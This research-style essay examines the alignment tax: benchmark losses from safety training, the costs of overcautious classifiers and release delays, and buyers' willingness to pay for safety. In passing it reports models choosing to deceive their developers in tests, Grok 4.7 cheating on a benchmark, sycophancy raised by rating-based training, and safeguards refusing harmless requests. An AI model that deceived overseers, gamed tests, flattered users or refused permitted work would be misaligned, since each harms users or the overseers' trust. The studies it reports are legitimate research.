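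alignment tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after it

A benchmark is a standard test, such as a set of mathematics problems. If a model solves 70 percent of the problems before the training and 66 percent after, the tax is 4 points. A negative tax means the model improved.

Amanda Askell and colleagues first studied the tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This makes the loss true by definition, like some of the military hypotheses that Levy criticized,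 whereas the subtraction above leaves open whether safety training causes a loss.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from an ordinary chat model, and trained it separately on two sets of 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. In the SafeChain examples, the model reasons at length before responding, while in the DirectRefusal examples it has a short, fixed thought and then refuses. The table shows each version's average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks, and how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful questions.

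| Version | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Score compared with the reasoning model | Score compared with the chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% | −22.6 | – |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% | – | +22.6 |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% | −7.1 | +15.6 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% | −30.9 | −8.3 |

Reasoning scores fell by 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. SafeChain lost about a quarter of a point of reasoning for each point by which it reduced harmful answers. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers by another 30 points, but lost about a further 0.8 points of reasoning for each of them. Because these are two different methods, the results don't form a proper curve of reasoning loss against safety, but they show that an additional unit of safety can reduce reasoning much more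 than the average unit does.

The training was also crude. DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors and included no ordinary problems to help preserve the model's existing skills. Frontier developers presumably take more care, so I don't expect losses of this size in their products.

A model can also lose performance without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another reasoning model, LIMO32B, its science score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

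Safety training seems to reduce a model's performance partly by making it forget. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps, and a step toward refusing harmful requests can undo something the model learned earlier. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to prevent this by removing the part of each step that would worsen the model's performance on a small sample of ordinary tasks. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and only the first mattered for ordinary tasks. If a safety step would move the first by 3 and the second by 4, the method would leave the first unchanged and still move the second by 4. Real models have billions of parameters, so the method can only estimate which changes to avoid, and it has to keep updating the estimate as the model changes.

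Sun and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Standard two-stage safety training lowered its average score across six general benchmarks by 5.1 points, and the new method reduced this loss to 1.9 points. Both versions became much better at refusing harmful requests. But in a one-stage comparison, the new method increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

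Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch. For some of them, about 1 percent of the text was extra documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The models then had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving their developers. The extra documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions that none of the documents covered.

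The models with extra documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks. The version that saw the documents throughout pretraining scored 11 points lower on both easy science questions and physical common sense, but no lower on following instructions. Adding the documents only near the end lowered scores by about 2 points on average. Each full run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. The true drop could therefore be smaller or larger than they measured.

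### Can safety training raise performance?

Some developers and researchers have reported a negative safety tax, meaning that safety training also improved performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the last stage of training its R1 model as making it more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. SafeChain reported that its training data improved some reasoning scores as well as safety. If these gains are real, a developer has a commercial reason to do the training even if none of its customers care about safety.

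Huang and colleagues tested the SafeChain claim and found losses on all three benchmarks, but they used only part of the SafeChain data, so their result doesn't completely refute it. The loss was also much smaller for a DeepSeek model, at 1 point on the science benchmark, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspected this was because SafeChain's examples came from a similar DeepSeek model. SafeChain also improved that model's safety less, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent.

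The gains in the other two studies are unconvincing. After standard safety training, Sun and colleagues' version of Llama3.1-8B improved from 22.9 to 26.9 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among GPQA's four possible answers, so neither is evidence of much scientific knowledge. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding the documents late raised a mathematics score from 35 to 37 percent, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

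Training on human feedback is a more plausible source of real performance gains, but safety is only part of its purpose. There is only weak evidence that training aimed solely at safety raises performance, and better evidence that careful methods can bring the performance loss close to zero on some abilities.

A researcher who wants to test the claim has to record performance gains as negative taxes. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a method meant to improve safety without reducing general ability, counts a fall in reasoning performance as a tax and a rise as no tax. That is reasonable for judging one model, but it would bias an average. If safety training lowers one benchmark score by 3 points and raises another by 3, the average change is zero, but recording the gain as zero would produce an average tax of 1.5 points.

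### Before what, and on which test?

The choice of baseline can determine whether the result is a loss or a gain. Huang and colleagues' SafeChain version scored 7.1 points lower than the reasoning model it came from and 15.6 points higher than the original chat model. A company could truthfully advertise such a model as better at reasoning than its predecessor, even after safety training. But the gain came from the reasoning training, and the new model would give harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model.

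Sun and colleagues define the tax by comparison with a model fresh from pretraining, but their experiments start from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The results therefore measure the tax from additional safety training and leave out any tax from the first round. The additional tax is the useful figure for a developer deciding whether to spend more on safety.

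A developer also needs to compare its model with the one it could have made by using the same resources to improve capability, and none of these studies includes that comparison. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score by 2 points, and using the same computing power for more reasoning training would have raised it by 3. The alignment tax is 2 points, but the model scores 5 points lower than the alternative.

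A more basic problem is that outsiders can't obtain the version of a frontier model from before safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, worked around this for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and edit. They removed the internal pattern that makes a model refuse, then had another AI model judge whether the edited or the original version gave more helpful answers. The prompts sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. They measured lost helpfulness by how often the judge preferred the edited version.

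In most of the models, this drawback was greater in other languages than in English, and speakers of many of those languages also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Qwen3 was an exception, with a smaller drawback in some languages, apparently because its safeguards often failed in them. A developer's competitive loss could therefore differ between, for example, its Korean and American customers.

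Editing a model might damage it in other ways, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model. Both learned from the same 60,000 examples, then one received 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary ones. The judge preferred the version without safety training in 57.9 percent of English comparisons and in an average of 41.6 percent of comparisons in four other languages. This matches the pattern for Qwen3 in the main experiment, so editing is less likely to have caused that pattern. The percentages don't show how much worse the losing answers were, and the remaining comparisons may include ties.

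Refusals explained only part of the cost. On two of the three sets of prompts, the original models refused barely more often than the edited ones, but the judge still often preferred the edited models' answers, mainly because they were more complete and easier to act on. A researcher would miss this difference by only counting refusals, or by only using mathematics problems, which rarely trigger a model's safeguards.

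Even among ordinary benchmarks, the choice matters a great deal. These are Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after two stages of safety training:

| Benchmark | Score before | Tax with standard training | Tax with the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| Language tasks with misleading changes (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
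| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH) | 88.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Standard training lowered scores by 12.4 points on one test and 0.4 on another. The new method reduced this loss on most abilities but doubled it on general knowledge. A company that sells a tool for following detailed instructions would care most about the first row, while one that sells a reference service might prefer the standard training despite its higher average loss.

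Combining benchmarks into one number can also mislead. Sun and colleagues summarize their results with an average gain that includes safety scores, and their new method raises it from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. Recalculating this figure from the individual scores shows that it averages percentage changes, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. About 86 percent of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, where the model answered 3.0 percent of the questions correctly instead of 0.5 percent. Sun and colleagues advise readers not to rely on the average alone.

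### Blocking legitimate requests

Much of what customers experience as safety comes from separate systems around the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes, a flagged prompt either got a refusal or went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the classifiers flagged some of their test questions.

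Blocked questions make a benchmark score ambiguous. If a model refuses 5 of 100 questions and answers 90 correctly, it scores 94.7 percent on the questions it answered and 90 percent on the whole test. The first figure is closer to what the model can do, and the second is closer to what a customer gets. The difference is performance lost to the safeguards, which comparing the model before and after training would miss.

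Anthropic loosened its safeguards after customers complained about how often the safeguards intervened. In September 2026 it released updated versions of Fable and of Mythos, the more restricted model that Fable is based on. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 percent fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. The 85 percent figure may describe an earlier change, because *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, dated August 7, 2026, had already announced that about 85 percent fewer biology questions would be diverted to a weaker model.

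Readers can't tell from these percentages how many customers the safeguards had affected. If the safeguards had interrupted 10 percent of biology questions, an 85 percent cut would leave 1.5 percent, and a hospital would notice immediately. Few customers would notice the same cut if the safeguards had interrupted only one question in a thousand.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 99 percent of its roughly 10,100 interventions will affect people who meant no harm. Cutting interventions by 85 percent would spare most of these people, but it would not reduce safety only if the classifier still caught the same 95 dangerous questions. Researchers therefore need to know the rate of missed dangers as well as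 the rate of false alarms.

More capable models may need stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks, and said that its classifiers would still block some harmless requests. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to intervene than Claude Opus 5's. How much a safeguard reduces usability can therefore change with each new model.

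OpenAI similarly warned customers that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or unauthorized behavior, and slow, pause or stop a task. Interrupting a task can be more disruptive than refusing a question, because the agent may have been working for hours. A false-alarm rate that is negligible for a chatbot could also make an agent unreliable, because an agent may take many actions to finish a task. If a safeguard checks 200 actions, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly stopping the agent at each one, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

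Safeguards can also put off customers without blocking anything, an effect that benchmark scores don't measure. Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and some testers withheld confidential questions as a result. Mowshowitz lists this policy among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. With the September release, Anthropic introduced a way to monitor business customers' use without storing their data, which suggests it thought the policy was losing it sales.

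### The price of a month's delay

Testing and fixing a model before release takes time, and Anthropic's revenue figures allow a rough calculation of what a delay might cost. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of the company's current revenue. Applying that share to third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion gives

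0.80 × $16.8 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $4.5 billion a month.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an amended filing put the quarter's revenue at $17 billion. This figure hardly changes the result.

A month's delay would probably have cost Anthropic less than $4.5 billion. Most customers would probably have kept using an older version, so Anthropic would have lost only the extra sales that the new models attracted. The 80 percent also covers several models, and a safety problem with one would not necessarily delay the others.

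The calculation omits customers who would have left for good, however. Let *u* be the share of the $4.5 billion that customers would have spent on older versions anyway, and *q* the share that would have moved to a rival for the following *T* months. The lost sales, in billions of dollars, are then

4.5 × (1 − u) + 4.5 × q × T

The table uses invented values for *u* and *q*, with *T* set at 24 months.

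| Sales that older versions would have kept (u) | Sales lost for the next two years (q) | Total lost sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | $4.5 billion |
| 50% | 0% | $2.3 billion |
| 90% | 0% | $0.5 billion |
| 90% | 2% | $2.6 billion |
| 90% | 5% | $5.9 billion |

If 90 percent of sales would have continued on older versions, losing even 2 percent of those sales for two years does more damage than the delay. Researchers would therefore learn more from following customers after a delay than from a more exact figure for the month's revenue.

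Revenue growth gives another rough estimate of the cost of a month's delay. Revenue rose by about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, or 13.6 percent a month. If all revenue had arrived a month later, the third quarter would have brought in about $15 billion, $2 billion less. This estimate attributes all the growth to new models, although some probably came from customers who would have signed up anyway. It also covers only one quarter, and a company that stayed a month behind would keep losing sales in later ones.

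Lost sales also differ from lost profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to expensive computing power bought at short notice. It would have needed less of that computing power with fewer customers. Contractual discounts and price cuts that came with new models reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, and a delay would have postponed some of the price cuts.

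A month's delay for safety work is likely to lose a developer more customers just after a rival's successful launch than in a month when nobody else releases anything. In September, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Shortly before, its chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down.

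Real delays are also hard to attribute to safety alone. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) thought the decision could pay off in the long run. But a company may have other reasons to hold back a model, such as the cost of running it for millions of people. A researcher should count only the delay that the precaution caused, which requires knowing when the company would otherwise have released the model.

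### From benchmark points to lost customers

A lower benchmark score hurts a developer competitively only if customers notice the difference and act on it. Suppose a safety measure lowers a model's mathematics score by 2 points. A company that uses the model to summarize insurance claims may see no change. But if a buyer picks the higher-ranked of two nearly equal models, the same 2 points could lose the developer the contract.

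Customers may also stay with a model that has fallen behind. *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis of the company by the investment research firm PitchBook before its share sale, estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last. Businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. If a 4-point lead would shrink to 2 points within six months anyway, a 2-point tax takes away about six months of that lead, and many customers might not switch in that time.

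Switching costs protect a careful developer's existing sales when safety training lowers its model's scores, but they also make it harder to win over a rival's customers with a safer product. The same tax could therefore cost a market leader little and a newcomer a great deal. To convert benchmark points into dollars, a researcher needs to know how much performance, convenience or money buyers would give up for a safer model.

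## Measuring what buyers will pay for safety

Almost anyone will say they want safer AI, because they give up nothing by saying so. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in price and other features, so getting a feature they like sometimes means paying more. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much people value each feature.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports such an experiment on 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. In June 2026, each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people would review the user's conversations, whether the company would train its models on those conversations, and whether answers would include sponsored content.

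### From choices to dollars

The analysis gives every plan a score, V, by adding up a weight for each of its features and a weight for each dollar of its price. The probability that someone picks plan A over plan B is

e^(V_A) ÷ (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

and a computer finds the weights that best fit the choices people made. The amount they will pay to avoid a feature is then

willingness to pay = weight on the feature ÷ weight on price.

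Zou's results imply weights of roughly −0.45 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar a month. Dividing the first by the second gives about $11, and Zou's more exact figure is $11.20. Suppose two plans are the same except that one promises no human review and may cost more. The formula predicts these choices:

| Extra monthly price of the private plan | Its score minus the other plan's | People who choose it |
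| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | +0.45 | 61% |
| $11.20 | 0 | 50% |
| $20 | −0.35 | 41% |

Willingness to pay is therefore the extra price at which people split evenly, and some of them would pay a good deal more.

If a rival copies the promise of no human review, the promise raises both plans' scores in the formula by the same amount, so people choose between the plans as they would if neither offered it. Customers are better off, but neither company gains market share. A developer therefore can't forecast its extra revenue by multiplying $11.20 by its number of subscribers.

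These are Zou's estimates for all three promises:

| Promise | Average value per month | For tasks that aren't sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The ranking of the features is more believable than the dollar amounts. Participants didn't have to pay, and people who don't take imaginary money seriously give price too little weight, which makes every feature look more valuable. If people gave price twice as much weight when paying real bills, the estimates would halve, and avoiding human review would be worth $5.60. Only 18 percent of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, which also suggests that the true values are lower, although some of the others may not have known that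 such plans existed.

Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimates, which could hide part of safety's value. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much. If safety mainly brings in people who would otherwise buy nothing, like the hospitals in the Alder example, a study of how people choose between two plans will miss most of the benefit.

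### Trust and market share

Zou also asked people which assistants they trusted and which they used. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 percent put Claude higher, and among those who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66 percent did. But only 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT and 25 percent for Gemini. Claude's share was much higher in coding, at a third of users, which suggests that people choose it for particular tasks at least as much as for its trustworthiness.

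Trust might still help Claude. About 76 percent of its users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou interprets this gap as trust that people gain through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been the ones who signed up. If trust comes from use, it may help keep customers but can't explain why they signed up in the first place.

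Many users also don't know how their assistant handles their data. More than 80 percent worried about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. People who did know had adopted an average of 0.34 more protective measures, such as deleting their history, than similar people who didn't. Each additional point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

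The choice experiment, by contrast, told everyone what each plan would do, so Askell and colleagues' warning about safety that buyers can't see applies to its estimate. If only the 40 percent who know their assistant's policy would respond to a change in it, the average value of a promise not to train on conversations falls from $2.97 to about $1.20. The developer could recover some of the difference by advertising the promise, but the advertising would add to the promise's cost.

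### Bids and flattery

Researchers can also ask people to bid. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a person states the most they would pay for a product, and a computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, they buy the product at that price, and otherwise they get nothing. Their best strategy is to bid exactly what the product is worth to them. If a subscription is worth $4 to them, they may have to buy it for $5 if they bid $6, or miss the chance to buy it for $3 if they bid $2.

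In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this procedure with 530 people from 52 countries, who talked with four models without knowing which was which, then bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The bids were hypothetical, so participants lost no money by overbidding and had less reason to be honest. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid real money from a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid 50 cents. That experiment measured what people would pay for access to AI, not for safety, but researchers could use the same method to sell people a safer version of a tool they already have.

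In *PRISM-X*, people bid 33 cents a week more for a model trained on many users' ratings than for an ordinary one, and 43 cents more for a model that also adapted to their own past ratings. This training raised the models' sycophancy, their readiness to flatter users and agree with them, by half a point on a ten-point scale. After controlling for answer length and three other traits, Kirk and colleagues found that each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2.25 points higher out of 100. Sycophancy would then account for about 1.1 points of the two models' rating advantage of 4 to 6 points. Buyers therefore seem to reward a little flattery, which is a fault if it misleads people.

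Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for more sycophancy. They had 1,510 Americans make decisions such as how to invest a sum of money, often after talking with a chatbot. In some conversations, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. Afterward, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For 1 percent of participants, the researchers carried out one of these choices.

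With the extra flattery, people were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the conversation slightly less useful and enjoyable. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o made them 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot, so the choice of model mattered much more than the flattery.

This is better evidence about cause than *PRISM-X* provides, because Conlon and Schwardmann changed only the instruction, while Kirk and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways. Even without the extra instruction, 62 percent of the considerations that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised supported what the person already wanted to do. The two results are compatible, since people may like that much flattery and no more. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less flattering than usual, so a developer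 can't tell from their experiment whether reducing flattery would lose customers.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for others

Some safety work protects the customer, for example by keeping conversations private or making an agent reliable enough not to delete its owner's files. Other work protects third parties, for example by making a model refuse to help a customer attack a power grid. Protecting agents from hijacking does both, since a hijacked agent could leak its owner's records or send fraudulent messages to strangers.

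All the features in Zou's experiment protect the user. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, came closer to measuring concern for others. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine using AI for medical treatment, a loan application or education. Each person chose 11 times between two systems, each with four of 11 ethical principles.

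Privacy came first, followed by fairness, transparency, trust and non-maleficence, or avoiding harm. Sustainability and solidarity, the two principles most clearly about other people, came last. The systems had no prices, so the results rank the principles but can't give their value in dollars. The participants imagined themselves as the patient, borrower or student, so avoiding harm probably meant their own safety to most of them. Avoiding harm mattered more than average in the medical setting and less in the financial one. It mattered far more to Australians than to people in China, so the payoff of the same precaution could differ between markets.

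Carroll and colleagues then grouped people by their choices. About 8 percent cared intensely about avoiding harm, giving it a weight of 2.08 and no other principle more than 0.71. The largest group, 47 percent, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people leave ethics to regulators, but people who clicked without reading would also have weights close to zero.

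A small group of customers who care a lot about safety can be profitable when the safety protects the customers themselves. For example, another 13 percent of Carroll and colleagues' participants cared far more about privacy than about any other principle. A developer could sell people like them a private plan without changing the product for everyone else. This doesn't work for safety that protects others. A safeguard against cyberattacks has to apply to the customers who might launch them, and those customers won't choose a plan that includes it. The developer has to impose it on everyone, including the many customers who would pay nothing for it.

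The two kinds of safety can also conflict. Human review was the feature Zou's participants would pay most to avoid, but a developer may need staff to read suspicious conversations to catch people planning harm. Users might mind this less if the company promised to read only conversations that an automated system had flagged. Zou did not test that version, and users might pay less than $11.20 to avoid it. Still, a study that counted privacy and monitoring together as "safety" could find no payoff because privacy attracted customers while monitoring drove them away.

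| Study | What people compared | Whom the safety protects | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou | Human review, training and sponsored answers | The user | Imaginary prices |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four models, two of them more flattering | The user, if flattery is harmful | Hypothetical bids |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usual and extra flattery | The user | No prices; 1 percent of people had a choice carried out |
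| Carroll and colleagues | Eleven ethical principles | Mostly the user; a few principles concern others | No prices |

A researcher could fill the gap by adding a feature to Zou's plans, such as a safeguard that stops other customers from using the model in cyberattacks but wrongly refuses one harmless request in 200. People's choices would then show whether they thought the protection was worth the inconvenience. Hypothetical prices would be especially unreliable here, because people can make themselves look good by saying they would pay to protect strangers, without having to spend anything. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar "green gap" between people's concern for the environment and what they buy.

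### Business spending

Companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, so their preferences matter more to its revenue than those of Zou's participants. The best-known data on companies' preferences come from Ramp, which manages businesses' expenses and tracks which AI providers they pay. Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, when 34.4 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October, the shares were 44.8 and 40.6 percent, as Ramp's economist reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

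These percentages are a rough guide to sales. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that they count any business that paid anything during the month, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that the businesses are mostly American. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the two companies' revenue from this group, so the average business in that 1 percent spends about 400 times as much as the average of the rest.

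Only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent, or half of those that paid, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of these businesses began sending its most sensitive work to whichever model it considered safer, its payments might shift but the adoption figures would stay the same.

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* offers the most suggestive evidence that businesses value something besides performance. Anthropic's Claude Code cost more than OpenAI's Codex and performed about as well, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. The article doubts that businesses' preferences are "purely about performance". Safety might be part of the reason, but so might habit, a fashionable brand, or qualities that benchmarks miss. A researcher who attributed all the unexplained demand to safety would be assuming how much buyers value it, not measuring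 it.

Businesses complain mostly about things other than safety. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* lists the cost of using Claude, its outages and its usage limits as threats to Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes companies alarmed by their bills, including one that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In May, Ramp (2026) reported that customers had turned against both Anthropic and OpenAI over policy stances, product updates and changes to billing. Some of those stances may relate to safety, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the adoption figures combine the effects of all three causes.

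SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew fastest in October, when its share of businesses rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs on Gray Swan's test, so businesses evidently don't refuse to buy from a developer whose models behave badly. But those buyers couldn't have seen Gray Swan's tracker, which launched in December. They may also prefer safer models but have found Grok's other qualities more attractive. Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's growth to its coding tools and a popular agent.

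None of this data separates safety from quality, price and reliability. Kharazian's new figures on spending by department might help. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending classified by department in October, and customer service for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. A chatbot that answers a company's customers can embarrass the company in public, so customer service departments should care more about harmful answers than engineers do. If customer service departments chose safer models more often than engineers at the same companies, and the models' price and speed couldn't explain the difference, that would be some evidence of demand for safety.

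Surveys of corporate buyers are useful only if they make buyers choose between safety and other things they want. Otherwise, a buyer who rates safety "very important" may rate everything else very important too. A contract is more informative if the buyer paid a stated amount for a specific protection, or rejected a cheaper bid that lacked it. Some buyers may treat safety as a minimum requirement, so a seller could win a large contract by reaching the required level but earn nothing extra by exceeding it.

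### Demand from actual usage

Usage records show what buyers choose when they spend real money. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million tokens, or short pieces of text) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60 percent versus 73). Part of the reason may be that Gemini was new and Google had limited its use at first. Fradkin suggests other possible reasons, including speed, downtime, license terms and "vibes", but did not measure safety.

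Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market when it came out. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of the previous Claude model fell, while use of rival models did not obviously change. A researcher who counted all use of a new, safer model as its payoff could therefore be counting customers the developer already had.

Estimating the value of safety from usage would also require a reliable estimate of how much price affects customers' choices. *State of AI* (2026), a larger study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This figure comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more, so it probably understates how much customers would respond to a change in one model's price.

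An error here would greatly distort estimates of willingness to pay. Suppose a safety improvement raises a model's use by 5 percent. If customers respond to price as weakly as that comparison implies, the improvement is worth as much to them as a price cut of more than half. If a 10 percent price cut would instead raise use by about 10 percent, the improvement is worth a cut of only about 5 percent. Fradkin recommends studying price changes within a single model, which would avoid much of this problem.

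No known demand estimate combines actual usage with a measure of safety. A researcher could produce one by adding safety scores to the OpenRouter data, along with each model's capability, price, speed and downtime. The scores would have to vary among models of similar capability, for the reason Ren and colleagues gave, and customers would have to know about the differences. Even then, the estimate would mostly cover safety that protects the buyer, because a company notices when an agent deletes its files but can't tell from its own use whether the model has refused to help a stranger plan an attack.

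## Measuring the effect of events on customers and investors

An event study measures how customers and investors react when a safety decision or a safety failure makes the news. It compares prices or sales just after the event with what would probably have happened without it. Choice experiments and usage records can't easily show these reactions. Customers may leave within hours, and investors may sell before anyone has counted the lost customers.

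### How an event study works

The researcher first chooses an event and a window of days around it, then estimates what would have happened anyway and subtracts that from what did happen. For share prices, the estimate usually comes from how the company's shares have moved with the market in the past. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies the standard formula to banks that received fines:

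abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares move with the market, and α is their average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from about a year of daily prices ending just before the event.

Suppose a developer's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day of a safety failure, the market falls by 2 percent and the shares fall by 5 percent. The formula predicts a fall of 3 percent, so the abnormal return is −2 percent. If the company was worth $100 billion, its shareholders lost $5 billion that day, but only $2 billion of that seems to be due to the failure.

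Shares also move for reasons nobody can identify. If this company's abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 points a day, a fall of 2 points is unremarkable. These random movements grow with the square root of the number of days, typically reaching 4.3 points over three days and 8.3 points over 11. A real loss of 5 percent might therefore stand out on a single day but be indistinguishable from random movement in an 11-day window. But a short window misses price changes from news that leaked early or that investors took time to understand, so researchers try several lengths. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), for example, uses windows of one, three and five days on either side of each event.

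Averaging over many events reduces the noise. With 25 similar, unrelated safety failures, the one-day average would typically vary by only half a point, but frontier developers haven't had that many similar failures.

The estimate of what share prices would have done without the event can change a result as much as the window does. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted listed companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in the use of AI. In the five days around the release of a new frontier model, shares in the companies most tied to AI use beat shares in the least tied by 1.7 percent. After Borri and colleagues adjusted for other known patterns in share prices, such as differences between large and small companies, the gap was 0.9 percent and the evidence for it was weaker.

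A comparison group can reveal that an apparent effect has another cause. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines how shares reacted to news about AI agents around February 24, 2026. Trading in companies that sell services was about twice its normal level, but trading in the comparison companies also doubled, so nearly all of the increase had nothing to do with selling services.

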